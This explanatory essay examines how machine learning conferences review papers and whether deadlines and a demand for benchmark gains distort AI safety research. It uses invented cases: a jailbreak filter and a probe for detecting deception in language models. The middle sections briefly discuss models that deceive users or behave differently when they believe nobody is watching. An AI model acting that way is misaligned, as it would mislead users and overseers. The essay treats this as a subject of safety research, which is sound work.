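# Machine learning conference deadlines, benchmark gains and AI safety papers

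## How machine learning conferences choose papers

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims their makers never intended. When they want other specialists to review their work before publication, they mostly submit it to three annual machine learning conferences: the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each has a single submission deadline, and the three deadlines are roughly four months apart.

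Critics think that conference deadlines, together with reviewers who look for measured improvement, distort AI safety research. They argue that researchers choose problems on which they can improve a score before the deadline, and so do less conceptual work and report fewer failures. Whether the critics are right depends largely on what the conferences ask for and how much authors gain by supplying it.

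### Why conferences and not journals

Researchers in most sciences give talks at conferences and publish in journals, but those in computer science, from which machine learning grew, publish at conferences. A viewpoint in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a large professional society for computing, accepts that this made sense for a young discipline but argues that it has since pushed the field towards short-term, deadline-driven research. The worry about deadlines is therefore older than most AI safety work, and it was first about computer science in general.

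*Choosing a venue*, a page of advice on a University of Washington site, attributes the higher status of conferences partly to historical accident. That status persists because the best researchers send their papers to high-status venues, and those papers maintain the venues' status. Computational Complexity's *Conferences versus Journals* (2004), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, describes most conferences in the field as more selective than its journals. Its extreme example is Steve Cook, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, mostly for one conference paper. Vrettas and Sanderson, in *Conferences vs. journals in computer science*, examined the citations of more than 195,000 conference papers and 108,000 journal papers, and also concluded that computer science places an unusually high value on conferences.

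Acceptance at a conference is a credential for an author. *Computer Science Should Stay Young*, in Communications of the ACM, responds to people who want department chairs and deans to hire and promote based on journal records instead of conference papers. Their demand makes sense only if conference papers now carry much of the weight in those decisions. Acceptance also gives a paper an audience. About 24,500 people attended the San Diego site of NeurIPS in 2025, according to the conference's fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025).

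Some machine learning journals offer rolling review, which starts whenever a paper comes in. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, journals also add several rounds of review, time to polish, and a closer check of proofs than conference reviewers usually manage. But they remain a minor route to publication. NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 papers from three journals to its 2026 meeting, compared with the thousands that come in through its own review.

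### From submission to decision

The main track of NeurIPS received 9,467 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). It accepted 5,290 of the 2025 papers, or 24.52%, a rate the chairs describe as on par with earlier years. NeurIPS had not posted totals for 2026 on its blog by late November.

Handling that many papers took 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs, or about one area chair for every 13 papers. Area chairs are senior reviewers who weigh a paper's reviews and recommend a decision. The chairs of the 2025 conference admit that growth makes review noisier, because they had to recruit more first-time area chairs and because even experienced reviewers may lack expertise in new topics.

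NeurIPS (2026) describes the process in its handbook for authors and reviewers. Authors submit up to nine pages of text and figures, plus references and appendices, and remove anything that would identify them. Reviewing is double-blind, so reviewers do not know who wrote a paper and authors never learn who reviewed it. While NeurIPS is considering a paper, its authors may not submit it to another conference or journal that would publish it.

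Each reviewer writes an assessment and gives marks from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality, then an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). A 5, a plain "accept", requires "good-to-excellent evaluation", where evaluation means the evidence, usually experimental, supporting the paper's idea. The handbook gives "limited evaluation" as an example of a weakness that might lower a technically solid paper to a borderline 4 or 3, and lists "weak evaluation" among the grounds for a 2. ICML (2026) uses a very similar scale. Neither conference requires a record benchmark score at any level, and a careful demonstration that some method fails could in principle count as excellent evaluation.

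Before the authors reply, the area chair writes an initial meta-review, a summary that lists what would have to change for the paper to be accepted. NeurIPS gives as examples an incorrect proof that invalidates the main theorem and a missing critical baseline (an existing or simple method against which authors compare a new one). It also asks area chairs to discourage authors from acting on unreasonable requests for more experiments.

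Authors then reply to the reviews in a rebuttal. At NeurIPS, they get 10,000 characters per review. They may report new results but may not revise the paper, and the decision is still based on the original submission. Reviewers and authors discuss the rebuttal, and then the reviewers and the area chair continue without the authors. Experiments run after the deadline can therefore help a paper only to a limited extent.

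The area chair then writes a final meta-review and discusses the decisions with a senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs and tries to keep their standards consistent. They use the reviewers' scores as a guide but can decide against them. In 2025, many area chairs argued for papers that reviewers disliked, and the program chairs often agreed. Other papers were rejected despite high ratings because an area chair had found a serious flaw. The program chairs also noticed that some reviewers raised a score only to end an argument with the authors, then stayed critical in private. At ICML in 2026, the whole process took about three months, including four weeks for reviewers to read the papers and write their reviews.

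### How to read a results table

Much of what reviewers discuss is a paper's table of results. Suppose a team builds Gatekeeper, a chatbot add-on that reads every request twice and blocks jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a model into helping with something harmful. The team tests it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. This one has 500 jailbreak prompts, and the first column of the table shows the share that the system blocks. A second column is there to catch cheating, because a system that blocked every request would get a perfect score in the first. Gatekeeper and all the numbers are made up.

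| Method | Jailbreaks blocked | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 41% | 99% |
| Keyword filter | 58% | 90% |
| Best earlier method | 79% | 94% |
| Gatekeeper | 84% | 94% |
| Gatekeeper with one reading only | 80% | 95% |

The keyword filter and the best earlier method are baselines. The earlier method's 79% was the state of the art (SOTA), the best score anyone had reported on this benchmark, so Gatekeeper's 84% is a benchmark gain of five points. Without that row, a reader could not tell whether 84% is impressive, which is why reviewers care so much about missing baselines. The last row is an ablation, in which the team removed the second reading, one part of its method, and reran the test. The score dropped to 80%, so the second reading accounts for four of the five points.

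NeurIPS gives submissions some protection from rival papers that appear in the last weeks before the deadline. For its 2026 round, it generally treated papers that went online after 1 March as contemporaneous, so a submission would not be rejected because one of them had surpassed it.

The table doesn't show whether Gatekeeper makes anyone safer. The team wanted a chatbot that holds up against people trying to break it, but tested it on 500 prompts written before Gatekeeper existed. The score is a proxy, a quantity used in place of the one that matters because it is easier to measure. Attackers who know about the second reading may well write a different sort of prompt. Researchers call it SOTA-chasing when a paper mainly offers a new best score and little in it will last. Gatekeeper might be a case of that or a real advance, and the five-point gain is not enough to tell which.

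### Four kinds of safety paper

Gatekeeper would work as a method paper that reports a benchmark gain. Such a paper seems fairly easy to review, because the results table covers the obvious questions and reviewers can easily spot anything missing from it.

Another team might decide that the 500 prompts are too easy and publish a new measurement, either 2,000 harder prompts or a better way of scoring them. Reviewers then have to decide whether the test measures what it is meant to measure. This is harder to judge, but they still have data to examine. NeurIPS runs a separate track for evaluations and datasets.

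A conceptual paper's main contribution is a definition, an argument or a framing, with no measured improvement. For example, a researcher might argue that a filter that blocks harmful requests and a model that has no inclination to help with them are safe in different senses, and define each one. A good definition can redirect years of work, but reviewers with a few weeks and a stack of papers have no benchmark results to help them distinguish it from an empty one.

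Another kind of paper reports a negative result, which is a finding that a method fails or that an effect people believed in is absent. Suppose a group reports that Gatekeeper blocks hardly any jailbreaks once attackers know how it works. This is the most useful of the four papers for anyone about to rely on Gatekeeper. But its reviewers must rule out the possibility that the group set Gatekeeper up badly, which is hard because a method has many more ways to fail than to work.

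Papers often combine these types. A new benchmark often comes with a method that does well on it, and many conceptual papers include a small experiment. The labels describe a paper's main contribution.

### The two halves of the claim

The critics make two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that fixed deadlines favour projects whose results will be ready by the next date, so researchers choose safety problems partly because they can be finished quickly. The second is that reviewers reward measured improvement, so researchers choose problems on which they can show it.

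In both cases the feared outcome is problem substitution, which means working in good faith on an easier problem instead of the intended one. For example, a doctoral student may want to know whether a model behaves well when it believes nobody is watching. There is no accepted way to measure what a model believes about being watched, and finding one might take a year or might not work at all. The next deadline is in four months, so the student asks a narrower question that can be answered in time, whether the model's answers change when the prompt mentions monitoring. The paper describes its scope accurately. But the next project builds on its code and dataset, other groups start comparing their scores with its scores, and after a few rounds the narrow question has replaced the original one without anyone deciding that it should.

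Reviewers can cause the same drift without a deadline. A reviewer who doesn't know the area well might ask for an experiment in a conceptual paper, or for one more baseline in a paper that already has an experiment. Each request is reasonable by itself. To avoid a second rejection, the author starts the next project by checking whether a benchmark exists and drops ideas that don't have one.

Conference selection could partly explain a shift in research toward projects that suit the conferences, even if no researcher ever changed course. If such projects are accepted more often, the researchers who already like them earn more of the credentials, get more of the jobs and train more of the students.

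The official instructions give some reason to doubt that reviewers favour benchmark gains. NeurIPS tells area chairs to encourage risk and to recognise that new approaches "can't initially yield state-of-the-art competitive results", and it adds that some papers need no extensive computational experiments. ICML tells reviewers that originality does not require a new method, and that better understanding of existing methods is equally valuable. But conferences seldom warn against habits that reviewers don't have, so these instructions also suggest that the bias exists. NeurIPS also tells its area chairs that unfashionable subjects often do not get fair treatment. The stated criteria can't settle the question, which has to be answered with evidence from what reviewers write and which papers are accepted.

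Deadlines also help people finish their work, and benchmark scores let outsiders check a claim and sometimes refute it. Many arguments about the future behaviour of AI cannot be checked this way. Narrowing a vague problem until it can be measured is a reasonable way to start a science. Replacing a hard problem with an easier one is therefore a loss only when progress on the easier problem no longer helps anyone understand the hard one and nobody returns to it.

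A large number of benchmark papers would not by itself show that conferences are responsible. Researchers may prefer measurable problems anyway, because such problems are easier to plan and to explain to an employer. The case for blaming deadlines would need evidence that researchers choose different problems when no deadline is near, and the case for blaming reviewers would need evidence that they mark papers down for lacking a number the argument did not need. Each cause also needs its own remedy, rolling review for deadlines and new instructions for reviewers' preferences.

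## One safety project through a year of deadlines

A safety team that began a project just after ICML's deadline on 28 January 2026 had 98 days until NeurIPS's deadline on 6 May. ICLR's deadline followed 142 days later, on 25 September, and ICML's next deadline is 119 days after that, on 22 January 2027. The dates in the table come from the conferences themselves, except for ICML's 2026 decision date, which comes from AI Scholar's *ICML 2026*, a third-party listing.

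| Conference | Abstracts due | Papers due | Decisions | Days from decisions to the next paper deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | 23 January 2026 | 28 January 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 6 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 4 May 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 1 |
| ICLR 2027 | 18 September 2026 | 25 September 2026 | 16 December 2026 | 37 |
| ICML 2027 | 14 January 2027 | 22 January 2027 | 3 May 2027 | |

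After a rejection, a team has much less than the full gap between deadlines to revise its paper, because it spends most of that gap waiting for the decision. Six days is enough to reformat a paper and fix some wording, but hardly enough for a new experiment. Reviews do arrive earlier than decisions. NeurIPS released them on 22 July, nine weeks before its decisions, so a team that expected a rejection could spend late summer fixing the paper.

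The 37-day gap after ICLR's decisions is new. In the previous round, ICLR announced its decisions on 22 January 2026, one day before ICML's abstract deadline. The time authors get between conferences therefore depends partly on dates that the organisers reset every year.

ICLR's abstract deadline also fell six days before NeurIPS announced its decisions, and neither conference lets authors have the same paper under review elsewhere. ICLR deletes placeholder abstracts and doesn't allow new authors to be added after the abstract deadline. Authors could still register a genuine abstract by 18 September, wait for NeurIPS's decision, and then upload the paper if it was rejected or withdraw the abstract if it wasn't. ICLR deletes submissions withdrawn before the paper deadline, but those withdrawn later stay public with their authors' names. A strict reader of the rules might count even an abstract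 alone as a parallel submission, so a careful team would have asked the program chairs first. Authors could also withdraw the paper from NeurIPS early, send ICLR a different paper, or wait for ICML in January.

An earlier version of ICLR's guidelines set the paper deadline for 16 September, eight days before the NeurIPS decisions. Under that deadline, authors with a paper under review at NeurIPS would have had to withdraw it before learning the result or skip ICLR.

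### A project on deception

Suppose a supervisor and two doctoral students want to detect deception in language models. The team and its results are invented. In early February 2026, they ask whether a model's internal activity can show when it is deceiving a user without having been told to lie. They plan to train a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers inside the model as it writes an answer to estimate whether the answer is a lie.

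To train the probe, the students need reliably labeled examples of lies and honest answers. Unprompted lies are very hard to label because a false answer might be a lie, a mistake or part of a story, and telling these apart requires some idea of what the model believed and what it was trying to do. Working that out and collecting enough real cases could take most of a year, and the NeurIPS deadline is 14 weeks away. Lies told on instruction are much easier to study, so the students tell the model to answer half the questions falsely and label each answer by the instruction it was given.

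So they choose instructed lies and plan to study the other kind later. This is a reasonable first step because a probe that misses instructed lies probably won't catch subtler ones. But what happens inside a model when it answers falsely on request may be quite different from what happens when it misleads a user to reach a goal, so a high score on the first task doesn't show that the probe would work on the second.

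By late March the probe works on one model. The team had planned to test three, and to include long tasks in which deception could build up over many steps. Both need more computing time, and other groups want the same machines for the same deadline. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, reports that some groups that share computers have agreed to give priority to different research areas according to conference deadlines, and that researchers worry they can't rely on national machines when a deadline is close. The team drops the other two models and the long tasks.

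In April the students decide what to measure. Half the answers in their test set are lies. The probe catches 95% of the lies and wrongly flags 5% of the honest answers, so its accuracy is 95%, compared with 91% for the best earlier method. That is a clear benchmark gain, which reviewers can compare with other papers. But the 95% accuracy figure would mislead anyone who wanted to monitor a model in use, where lies may be rare. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, then among 100,000 answers the probe catches 95 of the 100 lies and also flags 4,995 honest answers, so fewer than 2% of the answers it flags are lies. To measure performance on rare lies, the team would need a much larger set of honest answers, and its results would look worse than those in earlier papers.

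Five days before the deadline, one student tries the probe on answers that mislead by leaving something out, and it does barely better than chance. The team could find out why with another month, and the answer might be the most useful thing in the project. Instead, the students put the result in an appendix, add a sentence about it under limitations, and keep the title "Detecting deception in language models".

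Nobody has cheated. A sensible team with no deadline might also have started with instructed lies and one model, but it would probably have followed up the failure before publishing. This team could in principle still do that after 6 May, but in July the reviewers ask for another baseline and a second model, and the students spend August on those. NeurIPS rejects the paper on 24 September, and the improved version goes to ICLR the next day. If ICLR rejects it in December, it goes to ICML, which decides in May 2027. By then the students will have spent 15 months on a question they had planned to spend three months on.

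### The odds of trying again

Suppose a paper has a 25% chance of acceptance at each of the three conferences, close to the NeurIPS acceptance rate, and the decisions are independent. The chance of three rejections is 0.75³, or 42%, so the paper gets in somewhere 58% of the time. A paper with a 12% chance each time, perhaps because reviewers find its contribution hard to judge, has a 1 − 0.88³, or 32%, chance over three tries. It would need seven tries, spread over more than two years, to reach 58%. A student who has to graduate in three years could reasonably prefer the first kind of project, even while believing that the second matters more.

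The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that each committee decides independently. If a rejection partly reflects the paper itself, the next committee is also more likely than average to reject it. NeurIPS has run two experiments that test this.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first NeurIPS experiment on reviewer consistency, which they ran as program chairs in 2014. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or about 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with 22 in common. A different committee would have kept about half of the accepted papers, though the sample is small and Cortes and Lawrence put the true share between 38% and about 63%.

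In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report a larger version from 2021, when NeurIPS received more than five times as many papers. They duplicated 10% of submissions without telling the committees, which left 882 papers to compare. The committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), compared with the 35.1% expected if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted.

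Reviewing is clearly noisy, but the two committees agreed more often than they would have by chance. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with the average 22.7% if the decisions had been independent. In 2014, the chance was 17.5%. The 2021 figures count as rejected the 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the comparison is 18.0% against 26.2%, so the pattern holds.

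Resubmission helps considerably less than it would if committees decided independently. In 2021, 34% of the papers were accepted by at least one of the two committees, compared with the 40% that independence would predict. For three tries, independence would predict 54%. If a third committee also accepted 14.9% of the papers that the first two had rejected, the total would be only 44%. The real figure is probably lower, because papers with two rejections are likely to be weaker than papers with one.

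Those numbers describe papers that nobody changed between reviews, but real authors revise. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found that papers already online for more than three months before ICLR's deadline, many of them probably rejected elsewhere, had higher acceptance rates than new submissions in each of four years. Revision may have improved the older papers, or their authors may have resubmitted only the good ones. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) gives some reason to suspect selective resubmission. Of 24,900 papers that ICLR rejected, 71.2% never appeared again in any indexed venue or on arXiv, the server where most machine learning researchers post preprints, and only 280 later got into ICLR. Many authors evidently stop well before a third try, at least with that version of the paper.

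Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 680, of which 427 had appeared at other venues. The most common venues were AAAI, with 72 papers, and AISTATS, with 57. AAAI's deadline came six days after the NeurIPS decisions and AISTATS's came a month after. Cortes and Lawrence think rejected papers probably went to venues with early deadlines. This is decent evidence that dates affect where authors send a finished paper, but it is harder to observe whether dates affect which questions they choose to study.

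Noise in review scores may also encourage teams to submit too early. ICML warns that it can lead authors to submit more borderline papers in the hope of getting lucky. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) describes an idealised extreme in which every paper sent to a prestigious conference eventually gets in, after several rounds of review.

A conceptual paper's chances on resubmission depend on whether reviewers' mistakes are random or shared. Cortes and Lawrence point out that an advantage of inconsistent errors is that they may keep one type of paper from failing every time. If only some reviewers distrust papers without measurements, an author can hope for more receptive reviewers next time, but if nearly all do, resubmitting mostly wastes time. Neither experiment can show which is the case, because both report results for all kinds of paper together.

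### Testimony and measurement

The best-known complaint about deadlines comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who sat on the ICLR board and the NeurIPS advisory board. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning* (2020), he writes that students sometimes came to him two months before a deadline to ask for an idea they could carry out in that time. His group also published at vision and language conferences, so it faced a deadline roughly every two months. He thinks this system rewards incremental and half-finished work, and that authors often don't fix a paper after acceptance because they have moved on to the next one. He is convinced that some of the most important advances came from slower work.

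Bengio proposed sending papers first to a journal with fast reviewing. Conference committees would then choose what to present from the papers the journal had accepted, including work a year or two old. Authors would still want to finish in time for a conference, but they would gain little by rushing a paper out on a particular day because they couldn't be sure when the journal would accept it.

This testimony comes from someone who had seen many projects begin, and it describes almost exactly the behaviour that critics fear. It doesn't show how many students asked for such projects or what they would have worked on otherwise, and it concerns machine learning in general, not safety. Deadlines are also not the only possible cause. *A Revised Publication Model for ECML PKDD* (2012), a proposal for a European machine learning conference, cites a former journal editor who also blamed high rejection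 rates for a preference for cautious results, a problem that would remain even without deadlines.

*Position: The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of AI papers per professor in the field more than doubled in a decade, to over 4.5 a year. The figures come from CSRankings, a public database of computer science publications, and count professors who work in several areas as fractions. Deadlines may have contributed to the increase, but professors with more students would also put their names on more papers. Chen and colleagues also ran software that rates emotional tone on 405 Reddit threads and classed over 71% of the posts about conferences as negative. People who post on Reddit may well be unhappier than those who don't.

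Chen and colleagues make an argument about the timing of research but don't measure it. They say that AI results often go out of date in under seven months, so a paper may be stale by the time its authors present it, and may no longer be novel after one rejection. They object that conferences are too slow, while Bengio objects that conferences make people hurry. Both can be true, since an author whose result is ageing fast has more reason to catch the next deadline. Chen and colleagues propose separating reviewing from the meetings, with submissions reviewed in rolling cycles and authors presenting at smaller regional events.

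The most direct measurement of the last days before a deadline comes from *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025), which compared submission times with outcomes for 28,086 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. ICLR accepted about 44% of papers submitted at least a week early and about 43% of last-minute ones. Reviewers disagreed more about the late papers, which Jung and colleagues suggest is probably because some were unfinished or unclear. The difference of one percentage point doesn't support their conclusion that timing strongly affects outcomes. Both groups also had higher acceptance rates than the overall 38.9%, so acceptance doesn't simply fall as the deadline gets closer.

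Even a large difference would have been hard to interpret. Careful teams may finish early and also write better papers, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their results are only correlations. Upload time is also a poor measure of how a team did its research. The students with the probe could have submitted a week early and still have studied only instructed lies. A better test would compare what researchers planned to study with what they submitted, in groups with and without a deadline close by. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Jung and colleagues attempted that.

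### Ways around the dates

Researchers can share a finding without waiting for a conference. ICML lets authors post preprints and give talks while their papers are under review, as long as they don't advertise them as ICML submissions, and ICLR allows preprints too. The students could have posted their failed test on misleading omissions in June, and anyone about to rely on a similar probe could have read it that week. This matters in safety because a warning can be useful long before a committee approves it. But a preprint doesn't carry the credential of an acceptance, and the number of new AI preprints still rises and falls over the year, probably because of conference schedules.

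A team can also let a deadline pass. If the students had skipped NeurIPS and aimed for ICLR, they would have had 240 days instead of 98. No gap in this calendar is longer than 142 days, so skipping one deadline delays submission by less than five months. That delay is minor for a professor with several projects but serious for a student in the last year of a doctorate. Skipping also feels risky when rivals may be working on the same idea, and Bengio gives this fear as one reason students hurry.

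AI tools could loosen the constraint by letting teams fit more work into the same 14 weeks. In its call for papers for 2027, ICLR suggests that experienced authors can now finish some kinds of project in half the time they used to take. It asks them not to use the time saved on more of the same, and says "what we want most is your slow science". It advises newcomers who aren't sure that their work is ready to keep going and submit next year. The organisers seem to think that authors are rushing their work. But this is only a request, and a team that follows it still competes for jobs with teams that don't.

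ICLR also introduced limits it can enforce. An author may appear on at most 20 submissions, and at most one of them may lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. A qualified reviewer is someone who has published at one of the listed conferences or journals. The chairs write in an ICLR blog post that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. ICLR rejected a quarter of those before full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee.

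The cap of 20 will slow very few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number the year before. The chairs say that 20 is not a reasonable number and that they chose it partly to protect junior researchers in large groups. Other conferences have also set limits, including AISTATS, which allows 12 submissions per author but only three for authors without a paper at one of four named conferences.

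The one-paper limit could matter more for safety research, some of which comes from people trained in philosophy or other fields. The chairs concede that it may constrain established researchers who have published outside the listed venues, and junior researchers with a backlog of good papers that earlier reviewers treated badly. A single slot gives researchers a reason to submit their most finished work, as ICLR hopes, but a newcomer with a conceptual paper and a benchmark paper may submit whichever seems more likely to be accepted. Neither limit gives anyone a reason to spend longer on a hard question, and the number of papers keeps growing. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), submissions to ICLR 2027 look set to exceed 60,000.

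## What reviewers ask for at ICLR

In its guide for the 2026 conference, ICLR tells reviewers that a paper has to demonstrate new and relevant knowledge convincingly. That knowledge can be theoretical, experimental or mainly useful to practitioners, and reviewers shouldn't reject a paper merely because it falls short of the state of the art. Any new experiments they request should be small and should check results already in the paper. Authors needn't compare their work with papers published in the two months before the deadline, or with preprints that no peer-reviewed venue has published.

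The rule is clear and contradicts the critics' account of how conferences judge papers, but reviewers may not follow it. They had about three weeks to write their reviews for the 2026 conference, and a reviewer in a hurry can check a results table faster than an argument. ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so researchers can count how often reviewers make each complaint.

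### What the published reviews contain

For *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) collected 74,776 reviews of 19,077 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and 2025, along with the scores from before and after the rebuttal. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label the strengths and weaknesses in the reviews of 4,000 of those papers, using a fixed list of categories, such as novelty, experiments and writing, each with subcategories.

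Two of the researchers had drawn up the list by reading reviews of 20 papers, and they labelled the reviews of ten more by hand to check the model. Agreement between the model's labels and theirs was 84%. That figure is probably slightly too high, because they used the same ten papers to choose the instructions that worked best, but it is still good enough for identifying broad patterns.

Reviewers of low-scoring papers complained most about unclear writing and about experiments. The most common complaints about experiments were too few datasets, missing ablations, too little detail to reproduce the work and, especially, insufficient or weak baselines. Reviewers of high-scoring papers praised original ideas and sound methods.

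To see which complaints go with low scores, Kargaran and colleagues sorted reviewers' initial scores into four bands: low (1 or 3), 5, 6, and high (8 or 10). They fitted a multinomial logistic regression, a standard model for predicting categories. For each band, the model adds up a total

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x records whether the review contains a certain kind of complaint or praise, or how long its sections are, and the model learns b and the weights w from the data. The predicted probability of a band is exp(z) for that band divided by the sum of exp(z) over all four. Each kind of complaint therefore has four weights, one per band, and the published figure is their average size with plus and minus signs ignored. All the inputs are on a common scale, so readers can compare the figures with one another.

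| Weakness named in the review | Typical complaints | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty and contribution | Overlap with earlier work, no original idea, unclear contribution | 0.47 |
| Experiments and evaluation | Weak baselines, too few datasets, missing ablations | 0.32 |
| Methodology | Unrealistic assumptions, unclear algorithm | 0.23 |
| Motivation | Problem not shown to be important | 0.20 |
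| Results | Marginal gains, overinterpreted findings | Not among the 11 largest |

The 0.47 means that a complaint about novelty shifts the model's prediction about one and a half times as much as a complaint about experiments, not that novelty explains 47% of a score.

The complaint closest to "you didn't beat the state of the art" is the one about marginal gains, and its category doesn't make the list. This seems to count against the critics, but some of the demand for gains may be counted under other categories. "Incremental improvement" is a subcategory of novelty, and it could refer to a small idea or a small gain. Praise for results, which includes praise for substantial gains, does make the list, with a weight of 0.19.

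Selection seems to be a more serious problem. Authors know roughly what reviewers like. If nearly every submission already reports a gain, reviewers will seldom complain that one is missing, so the weight will be small however much they care about gains. Similarly, an employer who requires a degree will rarely reject anyone for lacking one if people without degrees don't apply.

### Why the weights show only correlation

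Kargaran and colleagues call their findings correlational, with good reason. A reviewer may find a paper dull, give it a 3, and then look for something concrete to list under "weaknesses". Some baseline is nearly always missing, so the reviewer can list that. In that case the low score led to the complaint. Or a rushed team may submit a paper with both a muddled idea and thin experiments, and the reviewer may mention only the experiments. The regression can't distinguish these cases from one in which the missing baseline lowered the score by two points.

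The model also predicts scores rather poorly. It reached 0.49 on macro-F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and counts each score band equally. A version that used only the number of words the reviewer had written reached 0.43, so the length of the complaints predicts scores nearly as well as their subject. Complaints are also normal for good papers. Reviewers wrote an average of 168 words about the weaknesses of papers that ICLR picked for talks, its top presentation category, compared with 206 for rejected papers.

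Some ICLR papers are rejected despite average scores above 6, and Jung and colleagues found that these papers had more widely spread scores than accepted papers in the same range. They read this as a sign that one strongly negative review can get a paper rejected even when other reviewers liked it. If that is right, a conceptual paper could be rejected because one reviewer insisted on a benchmark, even if most reviewers at the conference would not have. Such cases would barely affect an average over thousands of reviews.

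Authors may learn more from what happens after the first reviews than from the initial scores. In 2025, 23% of review scores rose after the rebuttal and about 1% fell. Kargaran and colleagues found that scores tended to rise when replies offered evidence, such as technical details, further analysis or new experiments, and to stay the same when replies were vague. Their estimates for individual strategies are noisy. ICLR, unlike NeurIPS, lets authors revise the paper itself during the discussion, so an experiment run in those weeks can help a paper more at ICLR.

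Authors can't repair every fault this way. *AppliedScientist* (2026) used a language model to sort the criticisms of 500 rejected ICLR papers. It attributed 48% of the rejections to execution (such as missing baselines, weak evidence and unclear writing), 35% to the idea itself, and 17% to both. The paper also presents an AI system of the same name, which revises papers in response to AI reviews. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in ideas. The sample of weaknesses in ideas is small and the judge was another AI, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

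An author who expects criticism therefore has a reason to prefer a project whose faults can be fixed. A team can answer a complaint about the baselines in a benchmark paper by running them, but it has no comparable experiment to run when a reviewer finds its definition unoriginal. This would push researchers towards measurable problems even if reviewers were initially equally hard on both kinds of paper. This is an inference from two studies that didn't set out to test it.

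### Newer reviews and AI reviewers

Reviewing has changed since Kargaran and colleagues gathered their data. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) tracked the complaints in ICLR reviews from 2020 to the current round, for the 2027 conference. Complaints about clarity fell from 24% of the total in 2020–2022 to 10%, perhaps because authors now have AI help with their prose. Other complaints therefore make up a larger share of the total.

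The same study found that a paper's reviewers increasingly raise the same criticisms, with the largest rise between the 2026 and 2027 rounds. If reviewers raise the same criticisms, a rejected author has less hope of finding kinder reviewers by resubmitting. The rise in agreement doesn't show whether the criticisms are about benchmarks.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) grouped the weaknesses listed by human reviewers and three language models into 14 themes. Criticism of weak baseline comparisons was particularly common in the models' reviews, while the humans more often complained about computing costs. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models for the 2026 conference if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the text. A reviewer who relies on a model may repeat its criticism of baseline comparisons without having a strong view about them.

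People who build automated reviewers may also write in the demand for improvement over the state of the art. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) includes a checklist meant to make a language model imitate human reviewers. One item is whether the results show "a significant and clear improvement" over state-of-the-art baselines. This is weak evidence about what human reviewers do, but it shows how easily an automated reviewer could end up with a criterion that ICLR has explicitly rejected.

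### Lazy reviewing in language processing

A smaller study, *LAZYREVIEW* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025), looked directly for the bad habits that the critics describe. It examined reviews from 2022 written for ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service for the main conferences on language processing. The service had already given its reviewers a list of superficial reasons for dismissing a paper, which it called "lazy thinking". Two items match the critics' charges almost word for word: that the results don't surpass the state of the art, and that the results are negative. The service responds that state-of-the-art results are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a scientific contribution, and that the community needs to know if something fails where people would expect it to work.

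Purkayastha and colleagues started with 684 reviews of 476 papers. GPT-4 pulled out 1,776 passages that might be lazy, and experts labelled 500 of them by type. The most common type was a demand for extra experiments without proper justification. Complaints about novelty and about language errors came next.

Neither "not state of the art" nor "negative result" was among the top three. These two counts bear most directly on the critics' claim, but they appear only as unlabelled bars in a chart. When a trained model labelled the other 1,276 passages, "not state of the art" became more common, though requests for extra experiments still came first. GPT-4 had picked the 500 passages because they looked lazy, so they are not a random sample of what reviewers write. The ranking covers only bad arguments and would leave out a well-argued demand for a higher benchmark score.

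There is particular reason to doubt the labels for negative results, because the trained model was especially bad at recognising them and human annotators had trouble too. In the example the researchers gave annotators, a reviewer asks why a method's score dropped by two points when it had more training data. Asking about an awkward number has little to do with rejecting a paper because its main finding is that something fails. Agreement between annotators was modest in general. A fresh group using the final instructions reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

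ACL Rolling Review considers a reviewer's demand for an extra experiment fair when the existing experiments are too weak to support the paper's claim. Otherwise, the request belongs among the suggestions and shouldn't count against the paper. This is a good test, and it is close to ICLR's own rule.

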